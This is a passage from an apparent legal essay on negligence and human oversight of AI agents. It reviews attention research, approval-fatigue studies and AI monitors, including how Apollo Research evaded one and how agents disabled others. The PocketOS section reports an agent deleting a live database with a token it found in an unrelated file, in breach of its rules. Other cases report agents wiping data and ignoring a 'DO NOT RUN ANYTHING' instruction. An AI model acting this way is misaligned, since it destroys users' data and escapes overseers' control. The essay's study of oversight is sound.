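An approver who reads nothing still fills four of the nine roles by being present, and her employer can truthfully say that it has a human in the loop. The corrective and resilience roles matter most for negligence, because the claimant has to show that better oversight would have prevented the harm. Friction can also help, since a queue of waiting requests gives somebody else time to notice that the agent is deleting things. But an employer that praises its approver for speed gives up that benefit as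 well.

The phrase "human in the loop" covers very different kinds of human involvement. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call such terms "vexingly ambiguous" and propose classifying human involvement by its causal role instead. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses ideas from computer science to distinguish trivial monitoring, a single human action at the end of the process, and continuing interaction between person and machine. An approver who only says yes or no at the end falls into the second category. The paper also criticises British and EU law for concentrating on arrangements that may not achieve what lawmakers want.

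### Older research on attention and trust

During the Second World War, Britain's air force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline in attention the vigilance decrement.

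Automation bias, or trusting the machine too much, is a separate problem. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid that usually pointed out important events. When the aid missed an event that the instruments plainly showed, students using it caught the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid.

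Htin cites a 2016 experiment by Robinette and colleagues in which a robot guided 26 people to a meeting room. It guided half of them badly. Then smoke filled the corridor, an alarm went off, and the robot pointed to an unfamiliar exit instead of the marked door they had come in by. All 26 followed it. In small follow-up trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still didn't leave by the door they knew. Htin's summary, in which everybody heads for a blocked exit, seems to combine the main experiment with these trials. People in a smoky corridor have less time to think than a payroll clerk, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a clerk will defer to software. But it suggests that seeing a machine fail once may not be enough to make people distrust it.

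Expertise only partly protects overseers from being misled by an AI system. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating presented as coming from an AI system. The inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among the five most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 45%. Five is a small group, but a company that defends its oversight by citing the overseer's qualifications should expect to be asked about results like these.

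### How well people supervise agents

Until August 2026, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asked most users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they are willing to say no when they pay attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* blames "approval fatigue". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns designers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

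A better test is to plant a danger and count how many people notice. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

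Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it was about to replace the requests with an automated check. The testers also had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs. Still, the decline over a session is what Mackworth's work would predict. If boredom explains the decline, it could also occur in real overseers, who get bored too. In the payroll example, reviewing every action was worth its cost only if reviewers caught more than 20% of errors, and these testers would not have reached that rate.

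People did much better in Yan's experiment. She asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these excessive actions and spent 142 seconds in total, about eight per action. They may have wanted some of the actions they let through, since nearly nine in ten let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Another group set rules in advance for whole categories of action and blocked only about 40%. They mostly chose "ask me", then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions when the agent asked. The groups reported similarly high control over the agent, so their impressions would have been poor evidence of how well they supervised it.

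Differences in design help explain why Yan's participants caught around 60% and Anthropic's testers 14%. Yan described the actions in plain language, more than a third of them were excessive, and the average session took eleven minutes. Anthropic's testers saw technical commands, only one of which was planted. People tend to miss a problem more often when it is rare, and an agent in ordinary use may go months without a serious error. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Short experiments with many planted errors probably overstate how well people oversee agents in ordinary use.

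### Better information, and false confidence

Some requests look harmless unless the overseer knows what happened earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

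The researchers gave 80 unpaid volunteers one of four screens. Each volunteer judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
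| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Showing people more information cut their approvals of unsafe requests from 55% to 32.5%. Organising the information better cut them further, though with twenty people per screen that further drop could be chance. A claimant could argue that a company showing its overseer one line of text chose a bad screen when a better one was available. The results are less reassuring for anyone who relies on approvals, because people with the best screen still approved about one unsafe request in four.

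Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that a better display can make people more confident without making them more accurate. They first watched twelve employees of a large technology firm use an agent that works in a web browser. Excluding runs that hit time limits or technical faults, people and agent together failed at one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve calculations of the savings from an aquarium pass. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which recorded that three items had been put in the cart, when the cart held only two.

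The team then designed a new display and tested it on twelve people. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The studies are small, but the pizza order shows why the source of the overseer's information matters. Hossain and colleagues accordingly took that information from a separate recorder that does not rely on the agent's description of its own work.

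There is less direct evidence on reviews of AI-written code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test in which 45% of AI-generated samples failed security checks, and other research which found that developers skip critical review and rate such code as safer than human code. The 45% figure doesn't measure how many of these failures reviewers miss. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes interviews in which seventeen developers said, in effect, that they spot-check an agent's work and rely on rules of thumb. That may be reasonable for code that also has to pass automated tests before anyone uses it, but it would be much harder to defend for code that goes straight into a hospital's records system.

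### Experience, and cases where people helped

As Claude Code users gain experience, they approve fewer actions and interrupt more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The share of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages) that users interrupted also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

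That is plausible, but a higher interruption rate doesn't show that people catch dangerous actions. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more guidance. On the most complex tasks, only 67% of the agent's actions had some human involvement, compared with 87% on the simplest.

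Human oversight has sometimes made a large difference. Michigan used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud and to take money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no human was involved, and 44% were wrong when someone had reviewed them. The reviewed cases may have differed in other ways, but the gap is so large that human review probably explains some of it. Even with review, nearly half of the accusations were false, so it would be strange to call the process reasonable.

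Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite several systems in which people working with an agent did better than the agent alone. But in a review of 106 experiments that they cite, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Adding a person helps when she has information that the system lacks, such as what the user really wanted. If she only second-guesses a more accurate system, she may make the results worse.

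### How many seconds per action

At the speeds that Hossain and colleagues measured, a reviewer working eight hours without a break could judge about 1,770 requests from short descriptions, or about 870 with the best screen. The payroll agent takes 1,000 actions a day, so one person could review them all only by relying on short descriptions, which would make her judgments worse.

Many agents do more than that, at hours when nobody is at work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found that it had run until 5 a.m. If such an agent acted once every ten seconds, it would take 2,520 actions overnight, and one person would need 23 hours to check them at 33 seconds each. With a hundred such agents running at once, one reviewer would have a tenth of a second per action, and the company would need more than 330 reviewers on duty to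 keep up. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that monitoring, a standard way of controlling human agents, will work for AI agents that operate at such speed and scale.

Human review is much more manageable if people check only irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, though this figure is rough because its model classified the actions. At that rate, the hundred agents would produce one irreversible action every twelve or thirteen seconds, and three reviewers could keep up. The payroll company's employee would need eleven minutes a day to review its twenty deletions.

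Designers can shrink the list further. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer reversible steps, such as drafts, trial runs and recycle bins, and ask for confirmation when a step is irreversible or ambiguous. The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to decide in advance which actions belong on the list, as the payroll company did when it chose bank details.

### Laws that ask for more attention than people have

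Htin argues that a regulator who demands a task people can't reliably perform is "effectively mandating a breach of duty". Attention fades during passive monitoring, and an overseer has little to do when the machine rarely fails. The law still requires her to step in at the moment of failure, when she is least ready. Eventually she will miss a failure, and she or her employer will then have broken the law.

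Ordinary negligence law largely avoids this problem because the standard is what a reasonable person would have done, and reasonable people also lose concentration. A court can hardly fault an overseer for failing at something nobody could do, but it can fault a company for relying on her to do it.

Htin's argument has more force against statutes, especially where breaking one counts as negligence in itself, but how much depends on what the statute requires. An agency could have complied with the approval rule in the early version of California's SB 833 by running its system at human speed, though that would have been expensive and perhaps foolish. A duty to watch a reliable system continuously and miss nothing, however, would be impossible to meet, because people's attention lapses even with shorter shifts and a second person watching.

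*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer" because the work wears down the abilities it requires. The paper recommends that developers design agents around the limits of human attention instead of adding oversight afterwards. It also recommends that organisations using the agents help staff stay critically engaged, and possibly add a second reviewer for consequential actions. A law could require measures like these without demanding constant vigilance from anyone.

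Anthropic opposes any rule that people must approve every action, saying that it would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in this view because it sells agents that get more done when nobody has to approve their actions. But the experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues also give little reason to think that approving every action would work well. Anthropic wants regulators to ask whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene. That is a sensible question, provided that the company has to prove that they are.

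### Htin's three duties

Htin proposes three duties to replace the bare requirement that a human be present. Deployers would have to design oversight around human limits, developers would have to show that their systems are robust, and both would have to monitor systems in use and report failures.

The deployer's duty mainly addresses overseers' lack of information and skill. Htin wants overseers to reason for themselves before they see the machine's answer. He also wants screens that warn them when the system is working outside the conditions it was trained for, and that highlight the data behind its output. He compares his proposed training on system failures to American railway rules, which require training on the limits of automatic train control.

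Htin would treat the use of an opaque system without such displays in a high-stakes setting as a breach. This goes further than the evidence supports, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a careful display that raised confidence but not accuracy. A court would do better to ask whether the deployer had tested its display on planted errors. The duty also doesn't ensure that overseers have enough time to review unless it includes a limit on workload. Nor does it address motive, since an overseer whose manager counts approvals per hour will soon learn to ignore the warnings.

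The developer's duty addresses errors that no overseer could catch, because they happen too fast or because nobody can follow the system's reasoning. A developer can build in a pause before deletions or a way to undo them. As an agent becomes more reliable, its overseer sees fewer errors and will probably catch a smaller share of them. Improving reliability is usually still worthwhile. If a developer cuts an agent's errors from 1,000 to 100 and the catch rate falls from 30% to 10%, the errors that get through fall from 700 to 90.

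The shared duty to monitor and report addresses failures that happen more than once. Htin would make it negligent to leave a known weakness unrepaired after release, such as a new way to trick a model into ignoring its rules. He compares this to a car maker's failure to issue a recall, and notes that a software update costs far less. The duty doesn't help the first victim of a failure. The furniture maker would have benefited only if an earlier customer had lost records, somebody had noticed, and the developer had then changed the agent. Overseers can't report errors they miss, so incident reporting works best where the other two duties are already working.

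### Whether reasonable care can rely on an AI monitor

If people are this unreliable, a company may prefer to have another AI system check the agent's actions. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The human testers blocked only six that it had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. Yan's automated reviewer flagged all seven excessive actions, but the people it consulted then approved 46% of them. If it had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all seven, but also three actions that the user needed.

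Results like these could make it careless to omit such a check, much as it was careless to send out tugs without working radios in *The T.J. Hooper*. Whether a company may use the check instead of human reviewers is a harder question, and the answer probably depends on the action. Anthropic says that its check doesn't eliminate risk, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. A deployer that stopped having people review those changes would have to explain why it ignored the manufacturer's advice.

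A court would also want evidence from someone other than the seller. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's check with synthetic examples designed to get past it. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements, though Anthropic warns that this isn't the error rate in ordinary use. The deployer would also need to show that the agent couldn't disable the monitor, which OpenAI's agents had done, and that the monitor didn't share the agent's blind spots, since two copies of one model may well make the same mistake.

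The company that chooses an AI monitor remains responsible for the choice, since the monitor can't owe a duty of care. If the payroll company had used one, the furniture maker's lawyer could ask how many planted errors it caught last month and whether anyone checked, much as she would about the employee.

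## Whose conduct is judged: developer, deployer, user or the agent

Several people and companies usually contribute to what an agent does. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to resolve a customer's complaint. She wants a draft reply, but her company has connected the agent to its customer records and outgoing email, and the software's developer has set it to send messages without asking. If the agent then discloses private information, a court has to ask what each party should have done and divide the blame accordingly, because the employee's request alone doesn't explain the leak.

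### What reasonable care asks of each party

The developer is in the best position to know how the agent fails. To take reasonable care, it should therefore test the agent under conditions its customers will meet, such as a missing password or two conflicting instructions, and warn them about the failures it finds. A payroll company learns almost nothing from a notice that AI can make mistakes, but if the developer warns it that the agent can delete anything its password gives it permission to delete, the company knows what to change. The developer must also provide a way to stop the agent in the middle of a task.

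The deployer knows what the agent will be working on, which the developer usually doesn't. The deployer also decides whether the task suits an agent, which files and passwords the agent gets, who supervises it, and what training those supervisors have. Kolt explains that under American agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, whoever appoints a human agent is liable for carelessness in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling" that person. He suggests a comparable rule for the companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents.

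The user normally owes the least care, and need only give clear instructions and take a sensible look at the result. Professionals owe more. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York sanctioned lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases invented by ChatGPT and kept defending it after others questioned whether the cases existed. Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that liability for a mistake like this should depend on what the software showed the lawyers. The developer may share the blame if the software presented invented cases as though it had retrieved them from a database, but the fault is mainly the lawyers' if the cases were labelled as unverified, with an instruction to check them.

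Kolt would divide liability according to how well each party could have prevented the harm and whether it has the resources to remedy it. Courts already consider something like the first factor in negligence cases. The second has little to do with negligence, because a company that took every reasonable precaution isn't negligent, even if it has the resources to remedy the harm.

### Comparative fault

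Under comparative fault, a jury can find several parties careless and give each a percentage of the blame. Suppose an agent deletes a car rental company's bookings and the company loses $20,000. The jury puts 50% of the fault on the firm that stored the data, 30% on the firm that ran the agent and 20% on the agent's developer. In some states each defendant pays only its own share, so the rental company collects $10,000, $6,000 and $4,000. If the firm that ran the agent is bankrupt, the rental company goes without that $6,000. Other states keep joint and several liability for at least some cases, which lets the rental company collect the whole $20,000 from any one defendant. That defendant then has to recover the other shares from the other defendants.

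A claimant's own carelessness can also reduce or bar its damages. If the rental company was 40% at fault for keeping no copy of its bookings, it normally recovers only 60% of its loss. State rules vary. In California, a claimant who was 90% at fault can still recover 10% of its loss, while in Texas a claimant who was more than half to blame recovers nothing. North Carolina still generally refuses damages to a claimant who was careless at all.

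A jury can't sensibly assign a percentage of the fault to the agent, because the agent has no money and nobody can sue it. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, a victim would lose 70% of her damages if the jury assigned 70% of the fault to the agent.

### How a coding agent deleted PocketOS's data

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, which held the live data those companies rely on. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the company's founder, Crane, published the next day.

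The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it hit a mismatch in its login credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. This required an access token, a kind of password that lets a program send commands to another company's service, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also permitted deletions. The agent sent a single command to Railway, which hosted the data, and Railway's system carried it out without requiring confirmation. The whole incident took nine seconds. The volume turned out to hold the live database, and the backups that PocketOS could see disappeared with it.

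On Saturday morning, people came to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct the rest from payment histories, calendars and emails. But Railway had a newer copy in the off-site backups it keeps in case of disaster. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Railway had restored the data by Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane.

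When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote a confession listing the safety rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything. It is stronger evidence that the agent's instructions contained those rules.

The table lists what each company could have done. None of them has published the costs, so these are rough estimates.

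| Precaution | Who could have taken it | Cost | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written rule against destructive commands | PocketOS and Cursor's developer | Almost nothing | No, the agent had such rules and broke them |
| A model that reliably asks before it deletes | Anthropic | A great deal of research, with no guarantee of success | Yes, if it worked |
| Human approval for commands to outside services | Cursor's developer or PocketOS | A delay at each command | Probably, if the person read the request |
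| Keeping the token where the agent couldn't read it | PocketOS | Perhaps an hour of an engineer's time | Yes |
| Tokens limited to one kind of operation | Railway | Some design work | Yes |
| A 48-hour undo for deletions by programs | Railway | Low, since it already had one for people | Yes, almost entirely |
| A recent backup with a different company | PocketOS | Storage fees and some setting up | Yes, except for the newest bookings |
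| Staff on call to recover deleted data | Railway | Weekend wages | Yes, if they had restored the data by Saturday morning |

The missing undo looks like the worst omission. A volume deleted on Railway's dashboard, the website where people manage their data, stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but the route that programs used had no such delay. Within days, Abdelwahab announced on Railway's own blog, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company had added the delay to that route. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) says the change protects customers from "a runaway script or an overeager agent".

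American courts generally don't let a claimant use a later repair like this one to prove carelessness, partly so that companies don't hesitate to fix things. They may allow the evidence to show that the repair was feasible, if the defendant denies that. The rule doesn't exclude evidence about the dashboard, because Railway had already given people an undo there before the accident but hadn't given programs one.

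PocketOS was probably careless too. It left a powerful token where an agent could find it, and it had no recent backup outside Railway. The two companies disagree about the token. Crane says that Railway's tokens had no limits, that nothing warned him of this, and that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway hadn't made it obvious which one to pick. They may both be partly right. Railway's *Public API*, a documentation page, describes tokens that work only in one workspace or one environment, apparently with no limit on what they can do there. If PocketOS needed the token for its live website, even a narrow one might have allowed the agent to delete the live database.

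None of these companies could easily call the accident unforeseeable. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit had wiped a live database during a freeze on changes, destroying data on more than 1,200 executives (Fortune, 2025). Crane also lists earlier failures by Cursor, including one in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands. The list would help a rental company that sued Cursor's developer. But the developer could answer that these failures were public, and ask why PocketOS let the agent work where it could reach the company's live data.

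A jury that focused on cheap precautions would probably put most of the fault on Railway and PocketOS. Cursor's developer might get a smaller share for failing to stop the command, especially since it advertised guardrails against destructive commands. Anthropic would be the hardest to blame, because nobody knows how to build a model that never makes this kind of mistake. The rental companies might still recover little from anyone, since losing a Saturday's business is a purely economic loss and software contracts often limit liability for it.

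### Tool, employee or contractor

Judges often deal with something new by comparing it with something the law already covers. For AI agents, the main comparisons are with a tool, an employee and an independent contractor.

If the agent is a tool, the person who uses it must do so carefully, and its maker answers for defects. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, prefers this view. Brinsa reports that in September 2026 Ferguson objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson added that when companies had said a system escaped human control, records later showed that it had followed its instructions. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, writes that a company's liability under consumer protection law extends to the actions of its autonomous agents. Ferguson was describing how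 he wants to enforce the law, and his remarks do not bind the courts.

Comparing an agent to a tool is useful in the PocketOS case because it directs attention to the people who supplied the agent's powers. But an agent can look for access it wasn't given, which an ordinary tool can't do. PocketOS's agent also did the opposite of what its written rules required, so a court that asks only how someone used the tool will miss part of what went wrong.

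If the agent is like an employee, the deployer would be liable for its mistakes at work even if the deployer had been careful. The rental companies could then claim from PocketOS without having to prove anything about tokens. But vicarious liability requires a wrong by the employee, and strictly speaking an AI agent can't commit one, because it owes no duty of care. A court would have to judge the agent as if it were a person, and would need a standard for doing so.

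Employers also control their staff through bonuses, fines and the fear of dismissal, which may not work on agents. Kolt points out that these incentives work because people want money and a good reputation. An AI agent doesn't necessarily have either motive. A developer could train one to value its own money, but its interests would then conflict with its user's. Incentives may also address the wrong problem, because agents often fail through incompetence in unfamiliar situations, which a bonus wouldn't fix.

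Monitoring is difficult even with human staff, since people often hire someone because they lack that person's skills. Agents also take on jobs that are hard to judge, such as running an online shop. Kolt notes that monitoring alone only identifies a problem, but he thinks agents are easier to monitor than human staff in one respect, because developers can make them record their activities automatically.

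A court can avoid the question of whether the agent itself did wrong by using negligent supervision, a part of employment law that makes an employer liable for its own carelessness in managing someone. But the court has to consider that supervision that works for a clerk may not work for software. A written rule and the threat of dismissal would stop most clerks from deleting a database. PocketOS had a written rule, but the threat of dismissal could not deter its agent.

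The third comparison is with an independent contractor. Somebody who hires a roofer chooses the result and leaves the method to the roofer, so she generally isn't liable if the roofer carelessly drops a tile on a passer-by. People often use agents similarly, giving them a goal and leaving the steps to them. But the passer-by can sue the roofer, who may well have insurance, while nobody can sue the agent. Treating agents as contractors would also reward neglect. Kolt quotes a warning by the philosopher Matthew Oliver that operators could "avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate". He also cites the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that people shouldn't get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an artificial one.

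Negligent supervision is the most useful of these ideas because it is the only part of the employee and contractor comparisons that doesn't require the court to pretend the agent is a person. It helps the victim less when the deployer has been careful.

### The Reasonable Agent Standard

Yao uses all three comparisons and tries to say when each applies. He starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people make and share plans. When two people paint a house together, each one's plan depends on the other's, and each adjusts to what the other does. An AI agent can seem to its user to share a plan in this way, so she trusts it and checks less. Yao thinks courts should look for the point where the agent's steps departed from what she had authorised. He distinguishes three kinds of interaction, one of which has two forms.

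| Kind of interaction | Yao's example | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use: a person controls each step | Editing text, or a calculator | The maker, under ordinary product law, if the tool is defective |
| Collaborative planning, where the agent pursues a person's goal | An agent told to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos agrees to a sponsorship of about $31,000 | Mainly whoever built or deployed the agent without limits on spending |
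| Collaborative planning, where a person follows the agent's advice | The lawyers with the invented cases | Shared, depending on what the software disclosed |
| Autonomous drift: the agent adopts a goal that nobody gave it | A companion chatbot gradually starts to encourage self-harm | The developer, under strict product liability |

The rule for drift comes from employment law. A driver who abandons his deliveries to visit a friend is on a "frolic", and his employer isn't liable if he hits someone on the way. Yao reasons that a user likewise shouldn't be liable for harm caused by an agent that has abandoned her task. The driver's victim can still sue the driver, but an AI agent can't be sued, so Yao makes the developer liable, which goes well beyond the old rule.

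To classify a harmful step, the court would examine the agent's log to determine whether a person had set an overall goal, whether a chain of smaller goals connected it to the harmful step, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent did something high-risk, such as an irreversible act, without asking. In the PocketOS case, a person had set a goal, and a chain of smaller goals probably connected it to the deletion, because the agent deleted the volume to remove an obstacle to its task, however unwise that was. The agent's written rules forbade the deletion, though its token allowed it, and nobody confirmed it. The court would therefore classify the deletion as collaborative planning and look for fault in how people had equipped the agent.

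If the court had called it drift instead, the developer would have been strictly liable. Liability therefore depends heavily on how the agent's goal is described, and the log may not be enough to settle that. One lawyer will argue that the agent was still trying to fix a login problem, and the other that it had adopted a new goal of deleting databases.

Yao also proposes a standard of care for developers, the Reasonable Agent Standard, which has four commitments:

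1. Before any high-risk action, the agent describes what it plans to do and waits for a person to confirm. High-risk actions include those that are irreversible, affect third parties, or have serious financial or legal consequences.
2. When someone may rely on the agent's advice for an important decision, the agent shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
3. During long or sensitive tasks, the agent checks from time to time that it is still pursuing what the user asked for. The developer might also limit how many actions it can take before permission runs out.
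4. Whoever controls the logs keeps records of instructions, actions and approvals that nobody can secretly alter. If records are missing, the court may presume that they would have hurt that company's case.

The name is a little misleading, because the standard concerns how people designed the agent, not whether the agent behaved reasonably. This makes it easier to apply, since a jury can find out whether a confirmation step exists without understanding machine learning. The fourth commitment is especially useful to claimants, who otherwise depend on records that the defendant controls.

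But a feature can be present and have little effect, as the low refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment showed. Yao acknowledges that people may get used to confirmation requests and that the standard is untested. The standard also focuses on the agent's design, but in the PocketOS case the least burdensome precaution was Railway's to take, and Railway had built neither the model nor the agent.

### Judging the agent against a person or a machine

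Some scholars want courts to judge the agent's conduct. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), the law professor Ryan Abbott argued that once a supplier shows that its machine is safer than a reasonable person, the machine's accidents should fall under negligence instead of strict liability. The supplier would then be liable only if a reasonable person would not have done what the machine did. Abbott wanted to give companies a reason to automate dangerous work. He also expected machines to eventually outperform people at some tasks, and courts to then compare people with a reasonable computer.

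Sunayana Rane's *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) addresses researchers more than judges. Rane argues that because AI models imitate human behaviour, the law's idea of a reasonable person can guide which behaviour researchers develop and test for. A developer might, for instance, test whether its agent stops and asks when a sensible employee would.

This test would appeal to claimants because they wouldn't have to find the flaw in the design. A reasonable engineer who couldn't log in to a test system plainly wouldn't take a token from an unrelated file and delete a volume without checking what it held, and a jury could see that without an expert explaining neural networks. The test would also supply the standard that vicarious liability lacks.

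Ramakrishnan objects that there is no clear baseline for such a comparison. A self-driving car can obviously be compared with human drivers, but it is much less clear whom to compare with an agent that reads ten thousand contracts overnight or finds tumours that no doctor can see. Even where people do the same work as an agent, they make different mistakes. Suppose a human clerk wrongly deletes one record in 1,000 and an agent one in 10,000, but the agent's mistakes are ones that no clerk would make. If the court judges each deletion separately, the agent falls below the standard every time it errs. If the court compares overall error rates, the agent meets the standard, and the customer whose records it destroyed gets no compensation.

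Comparing the agent with other agents doesn't solve the problem. Developers release new models every few months, so an agent that was better than others in January might fall short by June. Agency law also holds people with special skills to a higher standard. If courts applied that rule to AI, a medical agent would have to meet a higher standard than a general-purpose agent that answers the same medical questions. Kolt worries that the richest developers might then avoid making specialised agents and leave them to less capable companies.

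Mukherjee and Chang use the agent's behaviour differently, as evidence about the people behind it. They would examine its safeguards, what developers built it to achieve (as evidence of intent) and what it could predict (as evidence of foresight). A diagram of everyone involved, human and artificial, would then help the court trace each choice to whoever made it. They call this a "permeable" legal fiction because the court looks through the agent to the people. Corporate personhood, by contrast, can shield the people behind a company.

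Mukherjee and Chang's treatment of foresight is partly convincing. If an agent logged a deletion as dangerous and the deployer received that log, the deployer can hardly claim that nobody could have known. A developer that never sees its customers' logs is in a different position. Mukherjee and Chang would also treat developers as knowing the risks described in their training data. But large language models learn from a good part of the public internet, which describes nearly every risk, so a developer could almost never call a harm unforeseeable.

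For negligence, it seems better to judge the conduct of the people involved and to use comparisons between the agent and a reasonable person as evidence of whether those people took care. If an agent regularly does things that no sensible employee would do, a careful developer would have noticed in testing, and a careful deployer wouldn't have given it an access token.

### What California's AB 316 leaves open

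California's Civil Code section 1714.46, created by AB 316, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. If a rental company sued PocketOS in California, PocketOS couldn't defend itself just by saying that Cursor had acted on its own initiative, although Crane described the incident that way.

The law doesn't specify how much care is enough or, as Yao points out, how to divide responsibility among the user, the developer and the design of the system. In practice, defendants can still blame one another, but not the agent.

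It isn't obvious which arguments AB 316 forbids. The law allows evidence about foreseeability, so PocketOS could still say that no reasonable company would have expected an agent to look for a token in an unrelated file. This is close to the forbidden defence that the agent acted by itself, but PocketOS would have to talk about its own conduct, specifically what it knew about agents in April 2026 and why it left the token there. A judge could treat an argument as the forbidden defence if it would be the same whatever precautions the defendant had taken.

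The law may also not cover some important defendants. Railway only received the agent's command, so it arguably hadn't developed, modified or used the AI system that caused the harm. Cooper, its chief executive, told Leib that the incident involved a "rogue customer AI", and AB 316 might not stop Railway from making that argument in court. The claimant's best answer would be the ordinary negligence argument that Railway should have expected some customer's program to send a mistaken command and should have made the deletion reversible.

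### The moral crumple zone

When defendants can't blame the agent, they may blame its human operator, even if the operator had little control over what it did. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator similarly absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

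One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators made the accident worse by cutting the supply of emergency water, and early accounts blamed them for it, although somebody else had designed the light. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors similarly charged the safety driver but not the company.

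In a civil case, the employee operating the agent rarely pays. The furniture maker whose records the payroll agent deleted would sue the payroll company, which is liable for its employee's carelessness. But blaming the employee can still distort the result. If the jury decides that she caused the loss by not watching the agent, it may never ask why the developer let the agent delete files without permission. The payroll company then pays the developer's share as well as its own, and the employee may lose her job. A small company can also end up in the same position as the employee.

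A court can reduce the risk by first examining the precautions in order of how burdensome and effective they would have been, as in the table on PocketOS, and only then considering what any individual did in the last few seconds. It can then assign each party a share of responsibility only for precautions that party could realistically have taken. The payroll employee's share should be small, even though she was the only person watching, because she had forty requests in front of her and no control over the agent's permissions.

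Yao would count a user's choice to run an agent without supervision against her only if the choice was informed, specific and in proportion to the risk. Judges should be equally careful with a record that she clicked "allow", and the same conditions would suit a single approval like this.

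## Steamboats and factory accidents: when negligence law was not enough

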